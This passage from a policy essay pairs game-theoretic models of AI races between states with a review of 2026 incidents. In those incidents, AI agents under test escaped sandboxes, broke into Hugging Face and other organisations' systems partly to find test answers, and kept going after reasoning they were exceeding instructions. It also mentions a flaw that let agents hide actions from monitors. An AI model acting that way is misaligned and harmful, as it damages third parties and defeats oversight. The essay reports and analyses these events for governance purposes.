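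The actual delay may be much shorter than these upper limits, but at such a high hazard even a short delay matters. Five extra months of racing would carry about a one in three chance of disaster, and 15 extra days about a 4 per cent chance.

A tolerable lag of 15 years suggests that slow detection alone is unlikely to explain an endless race between states. An intelligence service would probably notice within a few years that a rival's largest AI programme had shut down. But the model assumes that news of a stop is always true. A government might announce a halt, close one laboratory and carry on in another. Its rival would then need evidence that no secret programme existed, which is much harder to get than evidence that a known programme had closed.

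### Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop

The lag matters more when a state doubts that its rival would stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that each player is a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. They call the chance that a player is not crazy its "perceived rationality", but in the July version of the paper they call it "trust". "Trust" seems the better word for states, because a government that sincerely thought AI was harmless would also refuse to stop, without being irrational.

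Suppose the average lag is one year and A believes that B would respond to a stop with probability q. Stopping first is worth 4.7 to A if B responds and 0.7 if it doesn't, while racing forever is worth 1.2. Using unrounded figures, A should stop first if:

4.68q + 0.74(1 − q) > 1.18

This requires q to be above 11 per cent. The states could instead agree to stop on the same day. Each would then be tempted to keep developing until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Waiting for confirmation protects a state from stopping alone, but it prolongs the danger if the other has kept its word.

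These two ways of stopping produce three zones. When trust is low, both states race forever in every equilibrium, so a disaster is certain to happen eventually. When trust is intermediate, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither would stop first on its own. When trust is high, a state would rather stop first than race forever, so an endless race is no longer certain in any equilibrium. The boundaries in the example depend on the lag:

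| Average lag | Low trust | Intermediate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7 per cent | 7 to 30 per cent | Above 30 per cent |
| 2 years | Below 9 per cent | 9 to 17 per cent | Above 17 per cent |
| 1 year | Below 11 per cent | None | Above 11 per cent |
| 6 months | Below 8 per cent | None | Above 8 per cent |
| 1 month | Below 5 per cent | None | Above 5 per cent |

Suppose each state thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival would stop. With a four-year monitoring lag, stopping together is worth 1.51 and waiting to check is worth 1.42, so an agreement to stop on the same day can hold. If better monitoring cuts the lag to one year, waiting to check is worth 1.65, and the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worth only 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing, so both states race forever. If the lag falls to a month, stopping first is worth 1.43, and an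 endless race is no longer self-sustaining.

Faster detection therefore undermines a simultaneous stop, because a state loses less by checking, but it encourages a state to stop first, because its rival responds sooner. In the example, better monitoring does harm when it cuts the lag from more than about two years and four months but leaves it longer than about seven months.

High trust doesn't guarantee that the states will stop, but it limits the chance of an endless race. If both would in fact respond to a stop, the chance that they still race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds of a response at the high-trust boundary to the odds that each state actually assigns. With a one-year lag, that limit is 25 per cent if each state sees a 20 per cent chance that the other would respond, and 1.5 per cent if each sees a 50 per cent chance.

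The amounts of trust in the table are small because the extreme hazard makes an endless race nearly worthless, which leaves a state with little to lose by stopping. In a milder case, with a hazard of 12 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent, α at 10 per cent and β at 6 per cent, a state facing a one-year lag would need to be 26 per cent confident in its rival before it would stop first. Instant news would reduce that only to 21 per cent. Monitoring can shorten the time a state spends exposed, but it can't show in advance how the rival will react.

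The harm from faster monitoring is also limited to certain lags and levels of trust. In the milder case, it disappears once the average lag is shorter than about eight years. Pairing monitoring with a clear order for who stops first is a better response than avoiding monitoring, because the agreement then does not rely on both sides acting on the same day.

### Pausing and resuming while safety catches up

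A government that halts AI development can usually start again. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* notes that the ceiling no longer applies if players can restart. The threat of resuming could help keep both sides from restarting after an early stop, or it could sustain a race past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026. They wrote it after Amodei called that month for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

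Each player now chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and can pause and resume whenever it likes. The safety threshold, below which there is no danger, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. Above the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises as the more advanced player's capability moves further past it. Players that pause when they are already above the threshold therefore remain at risk until it catches up.

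Racing means developing at full speed in every situation. Pacing is a more complicated plan:

- Two players level with each other at the threshold both advance at speed g, so they bear no risk.
- If they are level but a little above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.
- If they are level but too far above it, both race.
- A player that is behind develops at full speed until it draws level.
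- A player that is ahead may develop a little further, but then waits for its rival and for safety, unless racing on is worth more.

To compare racing with pacing, suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let r be 10 per cent, α − β be 6 per cent and g be 0.5. When both states develop at full speed, each one's benefits grow by 6 per cent a year. When both pace, they grow by 3 per cent. Starting level at the threshold, each state's payoff is:

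Both pace: 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/0.07 ≈ 14.3

Both race: 1/[r − (α − β) + hazard] = 1/(0.04 + hazard)

The two are equal when the hazard is 3 per cent a year. Above that, both states are better off if they pace.

Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for equilibrium also require that neither player would gain by departing from the plan. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With a constant hazard, this cutoff is the same 3 per cent, because a state at the threshold can always secure at least the joint racing payoff by racing. Racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is no more than (1 − g)α, which depends on α itself, not only on the difference between α and β.

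The cutoffs differ because a state loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If a state that is ahead slows to speed g for a short time, it permanently gives up (1 − g) of the progress it would have made in that time. Each unit of lost progress lowers its payoff by α. If its rival slows too, the state recovers part of this loss, because each unit of the rival's progress would have lowered its payoff by β. In both cases, the benefit of slowing is the hazard avoided.

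If α is 10 per cent and β is 4 per cent, the upper cutoff is 5 per cent, and there are three regions:

| Hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 4 per cent | 12.5 | 14.3 | Both |
| 6 per cent | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 4 per cent, both states prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but a state that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. More intense rivalry widens the range of hazards where this holds. If α were 16 per cent and β 10 per cent, joint pacing would still beat joint racing from a hazard of 3 per cent, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 8 per cent.

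At 6 per cent in the table, a state that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the leader's capability, so a leader that stays at the threshold keeps both sides safe until its rival draws level. A state that is already level with a racing rival cannot keep both sides safe by slowing down. The leader's gain seems to be the clearest reason in any of these models for a leading state to hold back before it has an agreement.

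Pacing also depends on where the states begin. At a hazard of 4 per cent, two evenly matched states would wait up to about two years for safety to catch up. If they were already so far ahead of safety that the wait would be longer, they would keep racing under the pacing plan. An agreement may therefore come too late, even between states that would both have kept to it earlier.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 3 and 5 per cent to 1.2 and 2 per cent. A hazard of 4 per cent then rules out racing as an equilibrium. But this result depends on the hazard jumping as soon as capability passes the threshold. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed, because a race then becomes dangerous only slowly.

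In another section of the paper, strategies can depend on all past moves, not only on the players' current positions. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, two players can sustain pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to them as racing. They use a grim trigger like that of Abraham and colleagues, but in this model the danger ends the game for both sides and a safe speed exists.

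Fudenberg and Koh show that when r plus the hazard is less than α, there are equilibria in which both players do better than they would by pacing, because they take turns developing above the threshold. People in other countries would bear part of the risk of this development without sharing the gains, so an agreement that suits both rivals could still be bad for everyone else.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

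Developers' internal systems are usually more advanced than their released ones. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays secret, and produces neither benefits nor danger, until its owner deploys it after a fixed time L.

A state that abandons pacing can therefore develop at full speed for L years before its rival responds. By then it has a lead equal to (1 − g)L years of full-speed development, and it keeps this lead even if both race afterwards. With a constant hazard, breaking the agreement is worth:

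1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL)

Here a is r − α + gβ + hazard and b is r − α + β + hazard. When the lag L is zero, the payoff from cheating equals 1/b, the payoff if both race. As L grows, it approaches 1/a, the payoff from racing against a rival that keeps pacing. With the earlier numbers and a hazard of 4 per cent, it rises from 12.5 towards 16.7. The payoff from pacing is 14.3, so cheating is better than pacing once the lag is long enough.

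| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 3.1 per cent | About 9 months |
| 3.2 per cent | About 18 months |
| 3.5 per cent | About 4 years |
| 4 per cent | About 9 years |
| 5 per cent or more | Any lag |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing. These lags are long partly because the example uses slow rates. If every rate, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. When the hazard was only slightly above the lower cutoff, pacing would then fail if the lag exceeded two months.

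Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by having an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside each company. Two rival governments would find it harder to admit each other's inspectors. They might accept inspectors from a third country, or limit inspection to how much computing power each side uses.

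Faster detection always helps in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could do harm. The two papers differ in what each side is trying to detect. Both sides in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are already showing restraint, so detection reveals a violation, while both sides in *Racing to Ruin* are still developing AI, so detection reveals that one has stopped. The second paper leaves out players that would never slow down, so it can't show the combined effect of secrecy and doubt about the rival. A government unsure whether its rival would respond at all might well need a much shorter detection lag than those in the table.

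The assumption that a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it is optimistic. If internal use were dangerous too, a state that cheated would expose both sides to the hazard at once, while its rival still believed both were pacing. The cheating state would have more to lose, but its rival would learn of the danger too late to act.

### Why the danger counts here and drops out in Tan's model

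Tan found that a shared catastrophe cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. The catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also harms both sides equally, but there a higher hazard makes the states stop sooner. In the example with a ceiling of 7.7 years, doubling the hazard at every date lowers the ceiling to about 5.4 years.

In Tan's model, each state assumes its rival will deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a state can see its rival stop and respond, so stopping can end the danger. Without that response, the result is much like Tan's. If a rival will never stop, a state in the exponential example gets 1/(r + hazard + β) by stopping and 1/(r + hazard − α + β) by racing, so racing is worth more however high the hazard is. The two models therefore differ less in how they treat the danger than in whether a rival would respond to restraint.

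Even when the rival does respond, a higher hazard reduces the overall risk only a little, because the states race for less time but each year is more dangerous. With the ceiling at 5.4 years, the chance of a disaster before the states stop is 41 per cent, compared with 45 per cent before the hazard doubled.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping removes the danger completely. The July version considers what happens if a permanent hazard remains, set by the most advanced system anyone has built. A state then bears the existing hazard whether it stops or not, and only the increase from further development counts. It should stop when:

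u ≤ (yearly increase in the hazard)/(r + hazard)

A hazard that is high but no longer rising therefore can't stop a race. Suppose r is 5 per cent and the other numbers are those of the 7.7-year example. By this rule, a state would stop after about 5.4 years, when the hazard reached 10 per cent. If there were also a constant background danger of 5 per cent a year, it would go on until year 7.7. Fudenberg and Koh explain that players already facing severe risk have little future left to protect. Under the original rule, in which stopping removes all danger, the same background danger would make the state stop a year earlier than it would without it.

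*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lies between these two cases, because the danger outlasts a pause but ends once safety catches up. That assumption is probably the most important one for governments to test. Both papers also assume that the two sides agree on how high the hazard is. If one government expected safety research to make its existing systems safe soon and the other thought it never would, they could monitor each other perfectly and still disagree about whether stopping was worthwhile.

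## June to December 2026: What rivals learned from real AI failures

Many of the models above assume that each side soon sees how the other's system turned out. In the second half of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents provide some evidence of how long news of a failure takes to reach a rival and what the rival does with it. They are poor evidence of how states would respond to a catastrophe, because they were survivable failures by firms, mostly during tests.

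### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

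Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the failure before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

OpenAI had earlier chances to discover the problem. An agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such behaviour within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team repaired an internal service that the agents had disrupted, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that work did not know what the internal team had seen in May.

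For almost eight weeks, a rival watching OpenAI from outside would have seen a clean record. An earlier section showed how a government can become overconfident when a rival hides its failures. Here OpenAI itself had not understood the failure, so even complete honesty would not have helped its rivals.

Outside reviewers could explain only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to the week from 7 to 13 July, after the warnings of May and June. In October, the two groups reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*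 (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic provides the clearest case of one developer learning from another's failure. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. It suspended all such tests the same day, when it saw signs that a model might have reached the internet, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It informed the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. On 30 July, Anthropic publicly disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude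 broke out of its cage* that two of the three had not noticed.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a system. A random check of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have found none of them. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, the search took about a day.

The models built for states mostly leave out this information spillover, which was fast and useful. It also fits Choi and colleagues' assumption that rival systems can share flaws. But the failures differed. The Claude models wrongly believed that they were still inside a simulation, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that they were probably exceeding their instructions and carried on. A rival's failure may help a developer decide where to look for problems more than it helps predict what those problems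 will be.

Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to run similar reviews. Axios reports that Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and in September Google confirmed an incident from May. Lowenstein Sandler warns that the first two disclosures, nine days apart, do not establish a pattern across the industry. The cluster of announcements also does not mean that failures became more common in July, since one announcement led to the search that produced the next.

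### How long the news took

The case closest to an incident between states involves Australia. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, part of the country's Medicare system. The breach took place on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI had no obvious strategic reason to hide the breach from it.

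The table sets these delays beside two others, which concern a pause in OpenAI's training in the autumn.

| Event | When it happened | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent first reaches the internet | 26 May | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face announces it, 16 July | 5 days |
| | | OpenAI traces it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
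| | | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | April | Anthropic finds it, by 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic finds all three break-ins | By 24 July | Anthropic tells the victims, 27 July | About 3 days |
| | | Anthropic tells the public, 30 July | About 6 days |
| Breach of the Australian portal | 18 June | Australian government receives a report, 10 September | 84 days |
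| Google's incident | May | Google confirms it, September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI pauses training | 20 September | OpenAI announces the pause, 25 September | 5 days |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | OpenAI announces this, 23 October | 22 days |

In Anthropic's case, the failure took months to discover and days to report. Better communication between rivals would have shortened only the reporting, because a government can't warn its rival about a failure that its own developers haven't noticed.

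The true delays are probably longer than those in the table, because it includes only failures that somebody found. In October, OpenAI was still finding cases in its review of its models' past activity, and by then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Whether anyone waited

Both companies slowed down after their own failures. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and the release of its next model, Astra. Anthropic temporarily halted some training, according to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

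OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company announced this second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI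 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In each of these cases, a firm responded to trouble in its own systems. Meta may come closest to having held back because of a rival's trouble. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But Meta had also found break-ins by its own models, so it is impossible to tell how much its rivals' failures contributed to the delay.

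Other firms kept to their schedules. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access, on 30 September, the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

These dates support only limited conclusions. Anthropic launched its model before OpenAI's pause became public, so the launch cannot have been a response to it. Google had five days' notice, which is very little time to reverse a major product launch. Both companies may also have looked at OpenAI's failures and judged their own systems safe enough to release.

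Choi and colleagues' model would predict that last possibility, since a firm whose own system has passed a good test may still release it after a rival's similar system proves unsafe. Firms that check and repair their systems after a rival's failure, then carry on, are behaving roughly this way.

The year's events show little sign of the free-riding in Keller and Rady's model, but they are a weak test of it. Most of these failures happened before release and did rivals no harm. No firm had to choose between deploying a dangerous system itself and watching someone else do so. A damaging public failure might have led to much more waiting.

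OpenAI's September pause is also relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's question of whether one side's restraint leads the other to stop. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, which is consistent with each preferring to stop if the other did. No rival joined the pause, but it ended only six days after it was announced, so this is very weak evidence that rivals would not follow a longer one.

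OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. A rival that had joined the pause on 25 September and waited for that announcement before resuming would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained. Outside monitors in OpenAI's offices could have prevented this. Without such monitors, a firm that joins a pause has to trust its rival to say when the pause is over.

### What a pause costs

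A developer's decision to pause depends partly on how much of its lead it would lose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 11-day pause would set a leading developer back about 0.4 points, if all its progress stopped and then resumed at the old speed. For comparison, the best score rose by 17 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

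How much a pause matters to a leader depends on how far ahead it is. If its lead over the next developer were three months, an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of it. If the lead were one month, the pause would use up more than a third. OpenAI writes that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities", which suggests it does not think its lead is long. Shelving a finished model could set a leader back much more than a short pause in training, because a three-month delay would use up all of a three-month lead.

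Against this cost stands whatever safety the pause buys. In the first section's running example, with p at 0.7 and the harm fully shared, the state that deploys first expects 13 and the follower expects −38. Suppose an 11-day pause raises p for the state's own system to 0.71. If it still goes first, it now expects 15.4. If h is the chance that its rival deploys during the pause, pausing is worthwhile when:

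15.4(1 − h) − 38h > 13, so h < 4.5 per cent

If the rival is equally likely to deploy on any day, this condition holds as long as the average wait until it deploys is more than about eight months. A three-month delay that raised p from 0.7 to 0.8 would be worthwhile above about the same average wait. Short pauses therefore sacrifice little when they find real flaws and the rival is not about to deploy. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its 11 days improved the odds by one point, more than that, or not at all.

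These estimates fit firms better than states. A firm in the lead usually has a better product for a few months. If a government expects the first powerful system to settle the contest permanently, a short pause early on would do it little harm, but the same pause near the end might lose it the contest.

### What the American and Chinese governments did

The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI incidents in the same autumn. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).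 The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

The channel's usefulness depends on what the two sides count as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the text defines an incident at all, and whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. VOA reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Few of the 2026 incidents would have met that standard. A high threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies but exclude the kind of limited failure that led Anthropic to search its records.

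Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The delays in the table support his view. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power grid, the company might need days to discover that its system was responsible, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Until then, Washington could not honestly tell Beijing whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

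Neither government agreed to slow down. Condon reports that Trump, after meeting Xi, said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted to stop its progress did so because it was leading China by a lot. In most of the models described here, a large lead makes it safer to wait, because the rival is less likely to deploy first, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which may make the US lead feel less secure.

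The United States and China continued both to compete over AI and to hold talks in November. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

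Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He had previously opposed regulation, and he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither could easily check from outside whether a person had approved an attack. Even if both kept the promise, they could still deploy new systems as early as they liked, because it would restrict only how they use AI in war.

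The record so far supports Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not stop the race, but only weakly. Condon reports that Trump thought fears about AI were overblown, and a government with that view would keep racing in any model. The incidents also did far less damage than the financial crash or engineered pathogen Tan has in mind.

Mutual waiting is even harder to test, because two countries that would prefer joint restraint but distrust each other are hard to tell apart from two that expect to gain by moving quickly, at least from outside. Talks about incidents could eventually help distinguish these cases if each government learned more about how dangerous the other believes its own systems are.

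By December, the most concrete measures were domestic. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the main American developers accepted the same dates, none of them should lose much ground to the others by complying. Auditors might also help developers discover their own failures sooner, which is the slowest step in the table. But the milestones CNA lists do not include reporting incidents to the government, which would have to know about a failure before it could tell China.
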